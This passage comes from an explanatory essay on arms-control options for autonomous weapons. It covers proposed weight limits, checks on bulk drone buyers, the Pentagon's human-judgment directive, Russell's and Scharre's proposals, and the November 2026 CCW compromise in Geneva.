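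The weakness of a ban on targeting people is that weapons that attack vehicles and weapons that attack people may differ only in their software, which the owner can change in minutes. If the Ukrainian account is right, the ban also would not have covered the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because its target was a propane tank. Still, a drone designed to attack vehicles usually costs more than a tiny one made to kill a single person, so the ban could keep factories from making the cheapest weapons for mass killing.

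Russell estimates that a million autonomous weapons a few centimeters across would fit in one shipping container. If a treaty set a minimum weight, such as 5 kilograms, a million weapons would weigh at least 5,000 metric tons and fill at least 200 containers at 25 tons each. That would make a secret stockpile much easier to notice. Inspectors could also check compliance by weighing a drone, without reading its code.

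A cap on the number of autonomous drones would be harder to enforce, because a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical. Inspectors would have to count all small drones, of which Ukraine alone makes millions a year, and no country at war would agree to that. Scharre describes a similar problem with promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Satellites can find missile silos, but keeping the promise depends on software and procedures that no government will show its rivals.

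**Bulk buyers.** Russell models his proposal on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. He told Crowder that a company that receives an order for 500 tons of a chemical that could go into a weapon has to find out who the customer is. He wants drone manufacturers to check their customers in the same way and report large orders. He later proposed that makers of civilian drones also build in limits on where the machines can fly and a hardware switch for disabling them remotely. Intelligence agencies would look for people collecting components or setting up assembly lines. He compares this with American rules on how much uranium a person may own.

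Kallenborn and colleagues independently suggest that police treat mass purchases of drones as a warning sign and teach sellers when to report them. Such purchases should stand out, since a hobbyist buys one or two drones and an attacker who wanted mass casualties would need thousands. The checks might also be fairly easy to introduce, because DJI dominates the market. A determined group could instead buy parts from many small suppliers, but it would then have to assemble thousands of drones without being noticed. The checks would not stop a government, which can order from its own factories and pass weapons to a group it supports.

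**Human judgment.** The best-known rule of this kind is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped write. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment in deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a person does not have to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but they can waive the review in an emergency.

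The directive therefore reduces the risk of accidents more than it limits scale, because it does not cap how many weapons one person may launch. Even a stricter rule requiring a person to approve each strike would not by itself stop a small crew from carrying out a very large attack, though it would leave the drones open to jamming.

The rule could also soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' control, endangering American troops and allies.

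CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A limit that applies only to drones would not cover this software, which may select thousands of targets and send their coordinates to cheap drones that fly where they are directed.

### Russell's treaty and Scharre's narrower measures

Russell argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons does not have to stop everyone. Instructions for making chemical weapons are easy to find, he told Crowder, yet nobody mass-produces the weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market. Some people would likewise still make a few dozen autonomous weapons under a treaty, but that would matter little, since an attacker with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand. He also argues that the major powers should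 want the treaty for their own safety. If they try to stop terrorists from building weapons of mass destruction, he reasons, they should also stop arms companies from building them for sale.

The comparison with chemical weapons has two problems. Russell said that the world comes down extremely hard on a country that uses them. Syria used them, and the United States, Britain and France launched missile strikes on it in 2018, but President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 2024. The larger problem is that armies gave up chemical weapons partly because they were not very useful against troops with masks and protective suits. Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so governments would lose much more by giving them up. A narrower ban, on weapons that choose people as targets, would be closer to the chemical case, because most armies do not yet depend on those.

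Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he understood the wish for a complete ban but thought it "just not realistic" because no major military power supports one. Many campaigners learned their methods in the 1990s, when governments agreed to ban antipersonnel landmines. Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the politics. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty, and it would be hard to tell Ukrainians to give up a weapon that might help them survive.

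He still thinks governments should act. Besides the ban on targeting people, he suggests an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1972 to prevent incidents at sea. He also wants shared standards for testing and "circuit breakers" that stop a system after a certain amount of activity until a person restarts it.

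Most of these measures would make accidents and unintended wars less likely without limiting a deliberate massacre. A circuit breaker could limit scale, because a force that had to stop after every hundred attacks would need more people to keep running. But an owner planning mass murder would remove the breaker. Checks on buyers and a ban on small weapons for killing people would do more against the danger Russell describes, because they restrict the supply before the weapons reach someone planning a massacre.

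### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. All 128 member states must agree on any decision, so a single country can block one. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that named the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state groups as a danger, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The resolution did not order treaty negotiations, because the United States and a few others opposed them. In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, this time calling for negotiations on an instrument.

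A month later the CCW held its main review conference in Geneva. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that it open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its complaints about procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

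Delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. It gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president said the experts would work out which weapons the existing laws of war already prohibit and which ones governments could regulate.

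Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules drafted within a year, regretted it. A campaigner quoted by Alabama Public Radio called it a "nothing burger". The agreement goes further than the CCW's earlier mandates, which asked experts to consider possible elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, as they did this year.

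Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that willing states should prepare to negotiate outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty this way after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. A treaty without the United States and Russia would not restrain two of the countries most likely to mass-produce autonomous weapons. But it could require its members to check bulk buyers and to stop their companies from selling small weapons that hunt people, which would make it harder for a terrorist group to find a supplier.

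In December 2017 Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. The Geneva group has until late 2028 to finish, which is after that ten-year period ends.
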